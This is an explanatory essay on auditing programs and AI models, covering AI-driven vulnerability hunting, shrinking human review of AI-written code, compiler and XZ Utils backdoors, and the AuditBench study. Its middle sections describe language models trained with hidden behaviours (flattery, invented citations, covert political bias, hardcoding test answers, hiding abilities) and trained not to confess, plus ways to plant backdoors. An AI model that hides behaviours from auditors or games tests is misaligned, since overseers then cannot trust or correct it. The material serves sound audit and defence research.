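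The researchers gave the model the source code and a working copy of the program on an isolated computer, and asked it to find a vulnerability. The model read code, guessed where a fault might be, and ran the program to test the guess. To stop copies of the model from finding the same fault, the researchers assigned each copy a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain something interesting. Another copy then checked each report and filtered out trivial ones.

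About 1,000 runs on OpenBSD produced the old fault and several dozen other findings, and cost less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the old fault cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed.

They also describe a 16-year-old fault in FFmpeg, a widely used library for processing video. It began as a harmless oddity in code from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Testers had run enormous numbers of random video files through the library without triggering it. People had also read the code, and some had presumably read the rewrite when it was new.

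Publishing code only allows people to look for faults. Faults in OpenBSD and FFmpeg lasted for decades in code that capable people had looked at. An auditor should therefore give very little weight to the argument that somebody would have noticed a fault by now, despite Eric Raymond's saying that with enough eyeballs all bugs are shallow.

The same cases show that reading code now costs less. The full $20,000 is small beside what Brundage and colleagues estimated for a whole audit, although it leaves out the people who checked the findings. The models are still changing quickly. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic says the version it released in November 2026 is better at finding vulnerabilities.

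### How many of the reports were right

By May 2026, Mythos Preview had found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Anthropic says that six outside security firms, and in a few cases its own staff, had carefully assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be high or critical.

So the model was better at finding faults than at judging how serious they were. An earlier, smaller check had given a more favorable result. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that outside experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating for 89% of 198 reports.

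The newest count is less favourable, though it measures something else. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells data about vulnerabilities, examined Anthropic's public ledger in November. (Glasswing is Anthropic's project for using the model to secure important software.) Of 37,966 reported findings, Anthropic had made 7,349 public. It had withdrawn 419 and marked 1,654 as duplicates and only 217 as fixed. Since September it had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

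A fix is good evidence that a program's maintainers accepted a report, but a missing fix is weak evidence that they rejected it, because they may not have got to it yet. The record of curl, a common tool for transferring data, suggests that the share of reports judged to be real depends a good deal on who is judging. Its maintainers decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Of five findings they had received earlier, VulnCheck counts three as false alarms, one as an ordinary bug and one as a vulnerability. Anthropic now claims that 94.2% of findings are real, and VulnCheck questions how duplicates and withdrawn reports are counted in that figure.

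Outsiders can't settle the matter while most of the reports are secret. Anthropic has a sound reason for secrecy, since details of an unfixed fault would help attackers. But Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* says it is a big problem that the company is in effect asking people to trust it. Carlini and colleagues published digital fingerprints of some unreleased reports. When those reports come out, anyone can use the fingerprints to confirm that the reports existed in April and that nobody has altered them since. Until then, the fingerprints don't help anyone judge whether the reports are correct.

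### What an auditor must trust

When a machine reader reports a fault and includes a demonstration, the auditor can run the demonstration and so needs to trust the machine very little. Memory faults are especially easy to confirm because a standard tool detects when a program touches memory it shouldn't. An earlier Anthropic model sent 112 such reports to the makers of the Firefox browser, and all of them were real. No comparable tool can confirm a report that a lending rule is unfair.

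If the reader reports no faults, the auditor has to trust that it examined every relevant file, could have recognised a fault, and would have reported it. A single report of no faults is poor evidence for any of these. The auditor can test the reader by planting known faults in a copy of the program and counting how many it finds, although planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones.

With two readers, the auditor can also estimate how many faults both have missed. Suppose reader A finds 20 faults, reader B finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. B found half of A's faults, so if the two readers find faults independently, B probably finds about half of all faults. B's 15 faults would then be about half the total, which makes the total about 30. The two lists contain 25 different faults, so both readers have missed about five. But two language models trained on much the same text are likely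 to miss the same faults, which makes their lists overlap too much and the estimate too low.

Relying on a large neural network to read the code is circular, since the auditor wanted code because nobody can read such a network's weights. The network may even come from the company under audit. One way out is to ask it for a proof instead of an opinion, but nobody has managed to specify "contains no faults" as a property to prove.

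### Would a symbolic model be shorter?

If reading is the bottleneck, shorter systems would help. Some people hope that a symbolic system could one day do a language model's work and be readable. The writer 1a3orn thinks this hope is mistaken. The argument in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* goes roughly like this:

1. A trained model's complexity comes from its subject. Networks trained on images, for example, build up detectors for lines, then curves, then eyes and faces.
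2. People write about everything that exists, could exist or couldn't exist. Any model that predicts human text as well as GPT-4 must therefore encode an understanding of the whole world, whatever its form.
3. So any such model, symbolic or not, would at first be very hard to interpret.

1a3orn measures prediction by perplexity, or how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

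The first premise is only partly true. The clock-face network is more complicated than its subject, and so were the ordinary models whose circuits Gao and colleagues shrank by training with fewer connections. None of this extra complexity came from the subject, but removing it took far more computing power, which supports 1a3orn's argument.

The second premise is stronger. A model can't reliably complete "The capital of Burkina Faso is" unless it has the answer somewhere, and the same is true of millions of other facts. Predicting text also takes knowledge that would be hard to write down as facts, such as how to tell when a polite sentence is sarcastic.

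A system can be too long to read and still be easy to search and edit. An encyclopedia is far too long for most people to read, yet anyone can find the entry on Burkina Faso, correct it, and compare it with last year's edition. A symbolic model that had to encode as much as a transformer would be long, but an auditor might still find or change one fact in it more easily than in the transformer. Length matters more for claims about the whole system, and even reading every entry wouldn't show what the entries do in combination.

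Cyc is the nearest thing to a test. Douglas Lenat began the project in 1984 to write down common sense as logical statements, such as that people can't be in two places at once. By common estimates, it held about 25 million rules and facts by 2017 and had taken well over 1,000 person-years. A trained reader can understand most of these individually, but reading them all at ten seconds each would take about 35 years of full-time work, not counting the time needed to check for conflicts between them.

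Even at that size, Cyc never came close to a modern language model's ability to handle ordinary text. This fits 1a3orn's prediction but doesn't confirm it, because Cyc wasn't built to predict text and people wrote much of it by hand. A program that generated its own symbolic rules might get much further. Nobody has yet built one that matches a transformer, so the prediction remains untested, though it is probably right.

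The argument doesn't apply to systems that don't need to understand the whole world. The lender needs three rules. If it handed its decisions to a chatbot, the auditor would face billions of weights that also encode facts unrelated to lending, such as the capital of Burkina Faso. People can't write down the rules for some narrow tasks, such as recognizing trees, but where they can, an auditor can reasonably ask why the developer used anything larger.

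### Code that machines write

Developers are producing ordinary code faster than people can read it. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its products and systems in May 2026. That figure is self-reported, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Google also report shares of 75% or more. The paper quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who says he barely looks at raw code anymore.

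*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what happens to review. It covers a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change that other people can review before it becomes part of the program. By April 2026 the company had roughly met the goal, and about 90% of the changes were labeled as written by AI.

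The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. Combining that growth with the shares that He and colleagues give for each kind of review produces these approximate numbers:

| Pull requests | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 310 |
| With some human review | 89 | 211 |
| With a written comment by a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
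| With no human review | 11 | 99 |
| With an automated AI review | 19 | 260 |

People at this company reviewed more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment. The typical change also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

The share of changes that only undid earlier ones fell slightly, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of fixes. He and his colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that such measures miss many defects. A fault like the one in OpenBSD would not show up in ten months of data. They also chose an unusually favourable company, with no limits on spending for AI tools, so results elsewhere may have differed.

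Public projects show a similar decline in attention. Bodkin and colleagues examined code from 224 organisations, including many prominent AI developers. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 46% as many comments per thousand changed lines as in early 2024, and 36% as many when the change showed signs of AI use. Fewer comments don't prove that people read less carefully, but *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written jointly by people and AI closed without any explicit review. Reviewing AI-written code may also take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds than human-written code.

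Someone who wanted to know whether the order of MYCIN's rules was deliberate could ask the doctors and programmers who wrote them. If a model wrote the code and a person approved it without reading it, an outside auditor loses a second reader and may find nobody who knows why a line is there. The instructions that people gave the model may be the best remaining record, so an auditor should ask the developer to keep them.

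Bodkin and colleagues propose that auditors examine the people as well as the code. An auditor would pick a piece of work at short notice and have those responsible explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it. The auditor would need to check only a sample. If a share f of all work would fail, the chance of finding at least one failure in n randomly chosen pieces is

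1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure. If 5% would fail, a 99% chance requires 90 audits.

Sampling is much better at exposing widespread carelessness than at finding one particular fault. If one of 10,000 functions is bad, an auditor who reads 100 at random has a 1% chance of seeing it.

The proposal would also require engineers to show that they thoroughly understand how their software works, but not to explain why the model they trained behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can yet do that reliably.

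## Authors who hide what a system does

An engineer may be unable to explain a piece of code because they haven't read it, or may explain it fluently while lying about what it does. If the people who built a system expect an audit and have something to hide, they can design the system to evade the auditor's methods, which makes a search that finds nothing much weaker evidence that nothing is hidden.

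Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a lender's program contains a secret rule, and uses a method that finds nine in ten such rules. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. But if the lender knew the method and prepared for it, so that the method would find only one in ten, the chance falls only to about 18%. Auditors rarely know which figure applies, because they can measure how often a method finds faults they planted themselves, but not how often it misses rules hidden by people who were never caught.

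### Why source text may prove nothing

A compiler can mistranslate a program by accident or because someone has altered it to do so. Paul Karger and Roger Schell described this kind of tampering in 1974, in a security review for the US Air Force. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, made it famous in his Turing Award lecture.

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes a compiler altered to add a secret password to the Unix login program. The compiler also added the alteration to new versions of itself, so Thompson could remove every trace of it from the source code. An auditor could then read the full source code of both programs, find nothing wrong, compile them again, and still get a login program that accepted the secret password. A reproducible build would not expose the alteration if everyone who repeated the build used the same compiler.

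Thompson concluded that no amount of checking the source code makes it safe to run code from people you don't trust. He added that he could have tampered with another program that handles programs instead of the compiler, or even with a processor's microcode. He advised trusting only code that you created entirely yourself, which would rule out almost all the code an auditor examines.

### Compiling the compiler twice

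David Wheeler, a software security researcher, worked out a more practical answer. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, describes a check that he had first presented in 2005, based on an idea that Henry Spencer posted online in 1998. The auditor starts with a compiler A, the text S that its developer says is its source, and an unrelated compiler T. The check has four steps:

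1. Compile S with A. The result should be identical to A, bit for bit. If it isn't, the auditor has to find out why before going on. A match doesn't clear A, because an altered compiler can reproduce itself too.
2. Compile S with T to get a new compiler, B. The instructions in B will usually differ from those in A, because T translates differently. But if S really is the source of A, then B should do the same job as A.
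3. Compile S with B to get another compiler, C.
4. Compare C with A. They should be identical, bit for bit.

The check works because A doesn't run in steps 2 and 3, so it can't add anything to C. If A contains something that S doesn't, C will lack it and the two files will differ. The comparison is fair only if T interprets the language of S the same way A does, the settings match, and the compiler always produces the same output from the same input.

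Compiler T may contain malicious code, as long as that code would not affect this compilation in the same way as the code hidden in compiler A. An attacker would therefore have to alter both compilers. The auditor can make this very unlikely by choosing a T that other people wrote, preferably before A existed. T can be slow, since it only has to compile one program.

Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), adds a formal proof and applies diverse double-compiling to four compilers. They include GCC, which is large and widely used in industry, and a small compiler that contains malicious code.

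A match shows only that this copy of A corresponds to S. S itself may contain malicious code, though an auditor can at least read it there. A mismatch can also have an innocent cause. In Wheeler's first demonstration, on a small compiler called tcc, problems handling certain numbers caused a mismatch.

Wheeler points out that the check can cover a whole operating system, not just a compiler, though this takes much more work. One trusted organisation could also do the check for everyone and publish digital fingerprints of the files that passed. The developer would have to show that organisation the source code but could keep it secret from everyone else, which would suit AI companies that don't want to publish their code.

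### The XZ Utils backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden way for those who know about it to make a system do something. In 2024 someone put one into XZ Utils, free compression software that many Linux systems use. On some of these systems, the program that handles remote logins loads part of XZ Utils.

Andres Freund, a software engineer who says he is not a security researcher, found the backdoor in XZ Utils because logins had become slow. *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) reports that logins on a development version of Debian Linux were using a lot of processor time and that a tool for checking memory use was producing errors. A login attempt with a non-existent user name took 0.299 seconds to fail before the backdoor and 0.807 seconds with it. Freund first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's copy, then traced the problem to XZ Utils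 itself.

He reported it on 29 March, about five weeks after the first affected version came out. Few Linux distributions had adopted that version by then, and most of those had it only in pre-release editions. As with Volkswagen's defeat device, people searched the code because someone had already noticed odd behaviour.

Reading the source in the project's public repository would not have been enough to find the backdoor. The repository contained most of it, but disguised as two compressed test files, which a reviewer cannot read as text. The build instruction that used those files was only in the archives that the project released for others to compile. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) reports that the account behind the backdoor had deliberately kept the decisive build file out of the repository.

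An auditor who compared an archive with the repository would have seen the extra file. But release archives often contain generated files that the repository lacks, so the difference alone might not have seemed suspicious. The hidden code also stayed inactive in some situations where an investigator would likely examine it.

Asking the author would not have helped either. When the hidden code caused memory errors, whoever controlled the account published changes, presented them as fixes, and discussed them on mailing lists. Freund concluded that the account's owner was either directly involved or the victim of a severe break-in, and thought the break-in less likely. An interview of the kind Bodkin and colleagues propose might well have produced a competent but false explanation.

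*Build Code is Still Code* (2026) describes a later attempt to detect the backdoor with Foreman, a program that monitors which files each build step uses. The researchers gave it a rule that the compiling step must not read the folder of test files, and it flagged exactly the two files that contained the malicious code. The rule is sensible for most software and requires no knowledge of how the backdoor works, but the researchers wrote it knowing where the malicious code was.

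*Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) compared the compiled library from before and after the attack. GPT-5 classified the change as malicious whether it was given its own summaries of the differences or those of the smaller GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini classified the change as malicious when given GPT-5's summaries but as harmless when given its own. Both models' training data may have included news reports about the backdoor, so this is weak evidence that they would detect a new one. Comparing compiled files is still useful because it covers code that never appeared in the repository.

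### Models trained not to confess

Researchers who study hidden behaviour in neural networks usually plant it themselves, so they know the right answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model with 70 billion weights. Each version has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

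To plant each of 14 behaviours, the researchers trained some models on conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, and others on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown it. The models often admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to confess. The milder training gave the models discreet replies to imitate, and the stronger training also used earlier confessions as examples of what to avoid. With two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of preventing confessions, this produced 56 models.

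The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeded if another language model judged that at least one guess was right. The researchers tried 13 sets of tools, with 16 runs per model for each set, or 11,648 runs in all. These are some of the results:

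| What the agent had in addition to chat | Uses internal activity? | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply already begun, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

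In the three best configurations, a helper model wrote many varied inputs and collected the results for the agent. When the agent used the same methods without a helper, it did no better than with chat alone. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it.

The 58.0% averages very uneven results. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents, the winning tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the milder training against confession and 82.6% after the stronger. It may have succeeded so often because completing a piece of text resembles how these models learned the behaviour. On models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse.

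Five of the tools read or change a model's internal activity. Their average effect also depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

| Source of the behaviour | Training against confession | Change from chat alone, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 |
| Conversations | Milder | Less than 1 |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 |

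One model was sceptical of AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a tool that lists active features, because the list included features for AI governance and criticism of government. But with one of the prompting tools, the agent discovered it in 15 of 16 runs. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The listed features were related to programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour.

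Tools could also mislead the agent. Steering a model towards honesty often made it report faults it didn't have, and the agent then followed these false leads.

For this kind of audit, better prompting currently helps more than looking inside the model. The weights must contain the information, since they make the model flatter its users, but the tools don't yet extract it in a form the agent can use. Having the weights also lets an auditor use every prompting tool in the benchmark, whereas many public chatbots don't let users have the model continue plain text or write the start of its reply themselves.

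### Training as a way to investigate

Newer tools make better use of access to the weights by training the model further. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made about 600 variants of the same Llama model with known behaviours, and trained one small set of additional weights that makes every variant describe its own behaviour. They report that the agent succeeded in 59% of runs when these weights were added to the AuditBench models, compared with 53% for the next best tool and 44% for the best earlier tool that uses internal activity. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best tool, so the lead over prompting may be very small.

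Shenoy and colleagues also tested two models that other researchers had trained to hide their abilities. A team with ten detection methods had failed to identify these models reliably. With the added weights, 33.0% of the two models' replies described some hiding of abilities, compared with 15.8% for similar models that weren't hiding any. An auditor would therefore need many replies and a good comparison model to conclude anything. The tool also works less well for behaviours that were already in the original model.

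Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, test for a behaviour by trying to teach it. They train a model on obvious examples of it but let only a small share of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour should learn to show it more readily than one without it. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the unmodified model, though the researchers had chosen models that showed their behaviours clearly.

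The method also worked on a behaviour nobody had planted. The open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the weights, the model showed this behaviour 64% as strongly as after full training. The figure was 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an earlier large search had found in this model. However, an auditor has to suspect a behaviour before testing for it this way, and Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with other tools in a realistic audit.

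None of these percentages shows how much easier or harder code is to audit than models. Nobody has given the same agent 56 programs with planted behaviours, and it's unclear what a program's equivalent of subtle flattery would be. The AuditBench score also allows ten guesses, and every model has something to find, so the score doesn't show how often the agent would wrongly accuse a clean model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that tools that find planted behaviours may not do as well on behaviours that arise naturally. XZ Utils is a single case, and nobody knows how many similar backdoors remain undiscovered.

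### What a trainer could hide in theory

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in some simple kinds of neural network. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient method can detect the backdoor, even with all the weights and training data. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a network to assess loans. The firm could then sell applicants a tiny change to their application that gets it approved.

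The networks in this proof have only one hidden layer, whose weights the trainer picks at random and doesn't train. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive the training that most networks go through. They also prove a weaker result for any model, which applies to auditors who can only send inputs and see outputs. This result assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as most cryptography does.

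*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a common kind of attacker, one who teaches a network its secret trigger only by labelling training examples, can't achieve this secrecy. A defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover the trigger by repeating the training procedure, since that procedure learns the trigger from examples. But an auditor who doesn't yet know whether there is a backdoor is unlikely to have any examples of inputs that set it off. Kaneko distinguishes recovering a trigger from detecting that one exists, and his proof covers only recovery.

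### Where hidden code has to be

Hidden code must exist as instructions somewhere in what the computer runs, so an auditor of code has a finite object to search. Thompson's secret password was missing from the source text but present in the compiled login program. Once Freund suspected the XZ library, he recorded the processor's steps with the hidden code active and inactive, and looked for the point where the two records diverged.

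An auditor who finds the code may still fail to recognise it. Compiled programs are slow to read, and authors can scramble them further. Wheeler reports that Thompson's demonstration also altered the tool for displaying compiled code to hide the addition. An auditor should therefore examine the files on a separate computer with independently obtained tools.

A network's weights are also finite, and a planted backdoor must be somewhere in them. But the weights that implement it can also serve many other behaviours, so an auditor could go through the entire file without recognising any part of it as the backdoor.

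An auditor of code can also ask the developer to account for everything that runs. This includes showing which source code each compiled file came from and how anyone could recreate each file of test data. The two files in XZ Utils would have been hard to explain. An honest developer can usually meet this demand, so a failure to meet it is a reason for suspicion. No developer can account for the individual weights of a large language model, so an unexplained weight is not in itself a reason for suspicion.

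## Behaviour that comes from interaction

Even an honest developer who can explain every line of a program may not know what the lines will do together. An interaction effect is behaviour that no single line or rule specifies. It appears only when the parts of a system combine with each other, with data or with other programs.

Two new rules are enough to produce one at the lender. The sales department adds a rule for applications that R1 refuses: the program lengthens the loan, which cuts the repayment by 10%, and submits the application again. The fraud department adds a rule that refuses anyone who applies more than three times in a day. For two applicants with an income of 8, the most R1 allows is 3.2:

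| Repayment asked for | Second try | Third try | Fourth try | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 | 3.51 | 3.16 | None needed | Approved |
| 4.0 | 3.60 | 3.24 | 2.92 | Refused as suspected fraud |

The second applicant applied once, for slightly too much, and the lender now suspects them of fraud. Both rules do what their departments wanted.

The problem occurs even in this program of five rules, and it gets worse with size because the number of combinations grows faster than the number of rules. A program with n rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10,000 rules form 49,995,000 pairs and about 167 billion groups of three. If the program doubles in length, an auditor has twice as much to read but about four times as many pairs to consider. Most pairs in an ordinary program can't affect each other, and slicing shows this for many of them. The count matters most in programs where any rule can affect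 any other.

### The rules that configured Digital's computers

Digital Equipment Corporation had a program of that kind. Customers chose the parts of their computers themselves, and some orders lacked an essential part or combined parts that didn't work together. John McDermott and his associates at Carnegie Mellon University wrote a rule-based program, first called R1 and later XCON, to correct the orders. McDermott explains in *The Formative Years* (1981) that the program worked out what to add or substitute, and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components of a typical system fitted together.

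XCON had about 750 rules when Digital received it in 1980. *R1 And Beyond* (Polit, 1984) reports that Digital's staff needed about a year and a lot of help from the university before they could maintain it, by which time it had about 1,000 rules. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) puts the total at 6,200 after seven years, with about half the rules changing every year. While the number of rules grew about eightfold, the number of possible pairs of rules grew 68-fold, from 281,000 to 19.2 million. If half the rules change in a year, three quarters of the pairs contain at least one changed rule.

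Soloway and colleagues report that XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming increasingly hard to change. This was partly because of how its language, OPS5, ran the rules. All the rules read and wrote one shared collection of facts, called working memory. At each step, the program had to pick one rule when several matched the facts. The University of Texas at Austin's *Conflict Resolution* explains that a rule can run only once on the same facts, and that rules matching the most recently added facts go first.

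Suppose one rule puts a disk controller into a free slot, another does the same with a memory board, and only one slot is left. The part the program recorded last gets the slot. If somebody edits a third rule so that it records the memory board after the controller instead of before, the board takes the slot and the controller needs another cabinet. The diff shows a change to the third rule, which doesn't mention slots.

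Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991) give another reason in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*: nobody had clearly stated what function each rule served. A maintainer could read a rule's conditions and actions without learning which other rules relied on it. MYCIN had the same problem with the order of its conditions, but it had only a few hundred rules, so its authors could more easily remember why they had written each one.

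Digital responded with a new language, RIME ("R1's Implicit Made Explicit"). Its designers divided the job of configuring a computer into subtasks. Each rule belonged to one subtask and had a stated role in it, such as proposing an action, ruling one out or carrying one out. A maintainer could then see which rules competed with each other without working it out from the age of the facts. Dividing the job this way also let people specialise, which mattered because Digital's product knowledge had become too complex for one person to maintain (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993, *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*).

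Soloway and colleagues assessed how maintainable the new version might be while Digital was still writing it, so their paper is better evidence of the maintenance problem than of whether the new version solved it. Li (1991) argued in *What's so bad about rule-based programming?* that rule-based systems were unmaintainable, untestable and unreliable by nature.

Wright and colleagues, reporting on their own product, describe a more hopeful experience with PROSE, which configured telephone equipment at AT&T. Some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as Digital's. One type of shelf had seven slots that could hold two kinds of circuit pack. PROSE's developers wrote this as the constraint that the number of packs of the first kind is at most 7 minus the number of the second kind. An auditor could read the conflict over slots in that one line, whereas in XCON such a conflict could come from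 the order in which rules ran. PROSE also checked its stored knowledge for contradictions, some of them before it ran. In exchange, the developers accepted a deliberately simple language, which had no general way to write "or" or "not".

Tools can find some interactions in ordinary rules too. *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* lists faults that a program can detect from the form of the rules alone, including redundant rules, conflicts, loops and gaps. For example, if one rule concludes M from A and another concludes M from A and B together, the second is redundant. But such a check might well miss the problem with the lender's retry and fraud rules, which comes from how often one sets off the other. Neither rule is redundant, and they don't contradict each other.

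### Modules and contracts

Software engineers try to prevent most parts of a program from affecting each other. David Parnas argued in 1972 that each module should hide a decision that is likely to change, so other modules can't depend on it. In the 1980s, Bertrand Meyer built contracts into a programming language. A contract states what a module requires from the code that uses it and what it guarantees in return.

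A contract for the lender's function "defaulted" might read:

- Requires: a credit record that is complete up to the date of the application, and a number of months greater than zero.
- Guarantees: the result is 1 if the record shows a default within that many months and 0 otherwise, and the function changes nothing else.

The auditor can now split the work into two proofs. The first shows that the function meets its guarantee whenever the requirement holds. The second shows that the lending program always meets the requirement, and that its decisions are right if the guarantee holds. The second proof doesn't depend on the function's code, so if a programmer rewrites the whole function, the auditor has to redo only the first.

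Dividing rules into modules greatly reduces the number of pairs to check. If 10,000 rules are split into 100 modules of 100 rules each, every module contains 4,950 pairs of rules, which makes 495,000 in all, and the modules themselves form another 4,950 pairs. The total is 499,950, exactly 1% of the 49,995,000 pairs that the undivided rules would form. Real modules are less even in size, and many pairs of modules have no connection. Jacob and Froscher (1990), in *A software engineering methodology for rule-based systems*, applied the idea to existing rules. Their algorithm divides the rules into groups, and maintainers then concentrate on the facts that carry information from one group to another.

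The saving is real only if the contracts cover everything that one module can do to another. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after launch because it reused guidance software from Ariane 4. The software converted a number related to sideways speed into a format that can't hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 4 never flew sideways fast enough to exceed that limit, but Ariane 5 did. Jean-Marc Jézéquel and Meyer later argued that the module should have stated the limit as a requirement. Other engineers replied that a written requirement would have helped only if somebody had checked it against Ariane 5's flight path, and nobody had tested the software on that path.

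Shared state is a common reason that a function's contract can't be relied on. If any part of the program can overwrite d after "defaulted" has set it, the function's guarantee is true when it finishes but may not be true a moment later. An auditor then has to consider every line that can write to d. Programming languages and operating systems can prevent much of this overwriting, which is why seL4's proof that one program can't alter another's data without permission is valuable.

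Timing can cause errors even when every step is correct. Suppose the lender limits a customer's total repayments to 3.2, and a customer with no loans sends two applications at the same moment, each with a repayment of 2.0. Two copies of the program each look up the total, find 0, approve the application and record the new loan. The customer's repayments now total 4.0, which is over the limit. If the second copy had started slightly later, it would have found 2.0 and refused. Tests would rarely reproduce the exact timing. A programmer can fix this by making each copy lock the customer's account until it has finished, and can prove that the fix works. But somebody first has to notice that two copies can run at once.

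A program may interact with programs that other people run, which no contract binds. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two sellers on Amazon each asking more than a million dollars for a textbook about flies. He compared their daily prices and worked out that the first seller was setting its price at 0.9983 times the second's, while the second was setting its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each round of updates therefore multiplied the prices by about 1.27 (0.9983 × 1.270589). At that rate, it would take about 52 rounds for a $100 price to reach $23.7 million, the peak that Eisen recorded. An auditor with only the first seller's code would have found a sensible rule for slightly undercutting a competitor, but not the second seller's rule, which made the prices climb.

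### Toyota's throttle software

Several of these problems arose together in a dispute over Toyota's cars. After many drivers reported that their Toyotas had accelerated by themselves, the US road safety regulator asked NASA to look for an electronic cause. Over about ten months, NASA's engineers tested cars and hardware and analysed more than 280,000 lines of software. They examined the 2005 Camry's source code using static analysis, models of the program's logic, and calculations of how long its tasks could take.

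NASA reported in February 2011 that these tools had revealed no software defect that could cause unintended acceleration by itself. It concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings drivers had described, but added that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur". Its engineers had described how it might happen. A malfunction in the main processor could open the throttle, keep the engine running normally, and go undetected by the second processor, which monitored the first.

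Michael Barr, an expert on software for embedded devices, reached a different view. He testified in October 2013 for the plaintiffs in Bookout v. Toyota, an Oklahoma case about a 2007 crash in which a Camry's driver was injured and her passenger died. He and his colleagues had studied the source code for about a year and a half in a guarded room. His account runs as follows:

1. The main processor shared its time among 24 tasks. One of them, which the court knew only as Task X, calculated the throttle angle and also ran several of the safety checks.
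2. The operating system kept its list of active tasks in memory. If a hardware fault or a software bug changed one bit there, Task X could stop while the other tasks carried on.
3. The throttle could then stay open at its last setting, and the safety checks inside Task X would have stopped too.
4. A watchdog timer, which restarts a computer that has hung, did not reliably notice the death of a single task.
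5. The second processor could notice when the driver pressed or released the brake. A driver who was already braking when Task X died might have to let go of the brake completely before this check worked.

Step 5 depends on what the driver does with their foot. An auditor who searched the program for a line that opens the throttle without the driver would find none. The program also had a lot of shared state. Philip Koopman, another of the plaintiffs' experts, put the number of global variables, which any part of a program can read or change, at around 10,000.

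NASA and Barr disagreed less about the program's text than their conclusions suggest. NASA looked mainly for a defect that could cause the failure by itself, whereas Barr asked what would happen if part of the memory was corrupted. They also had different information about the hardware. Barr testified that Toyota had told NASA the main processor's memory corrected such errors automatically, when in the 2005 Camry it did not.

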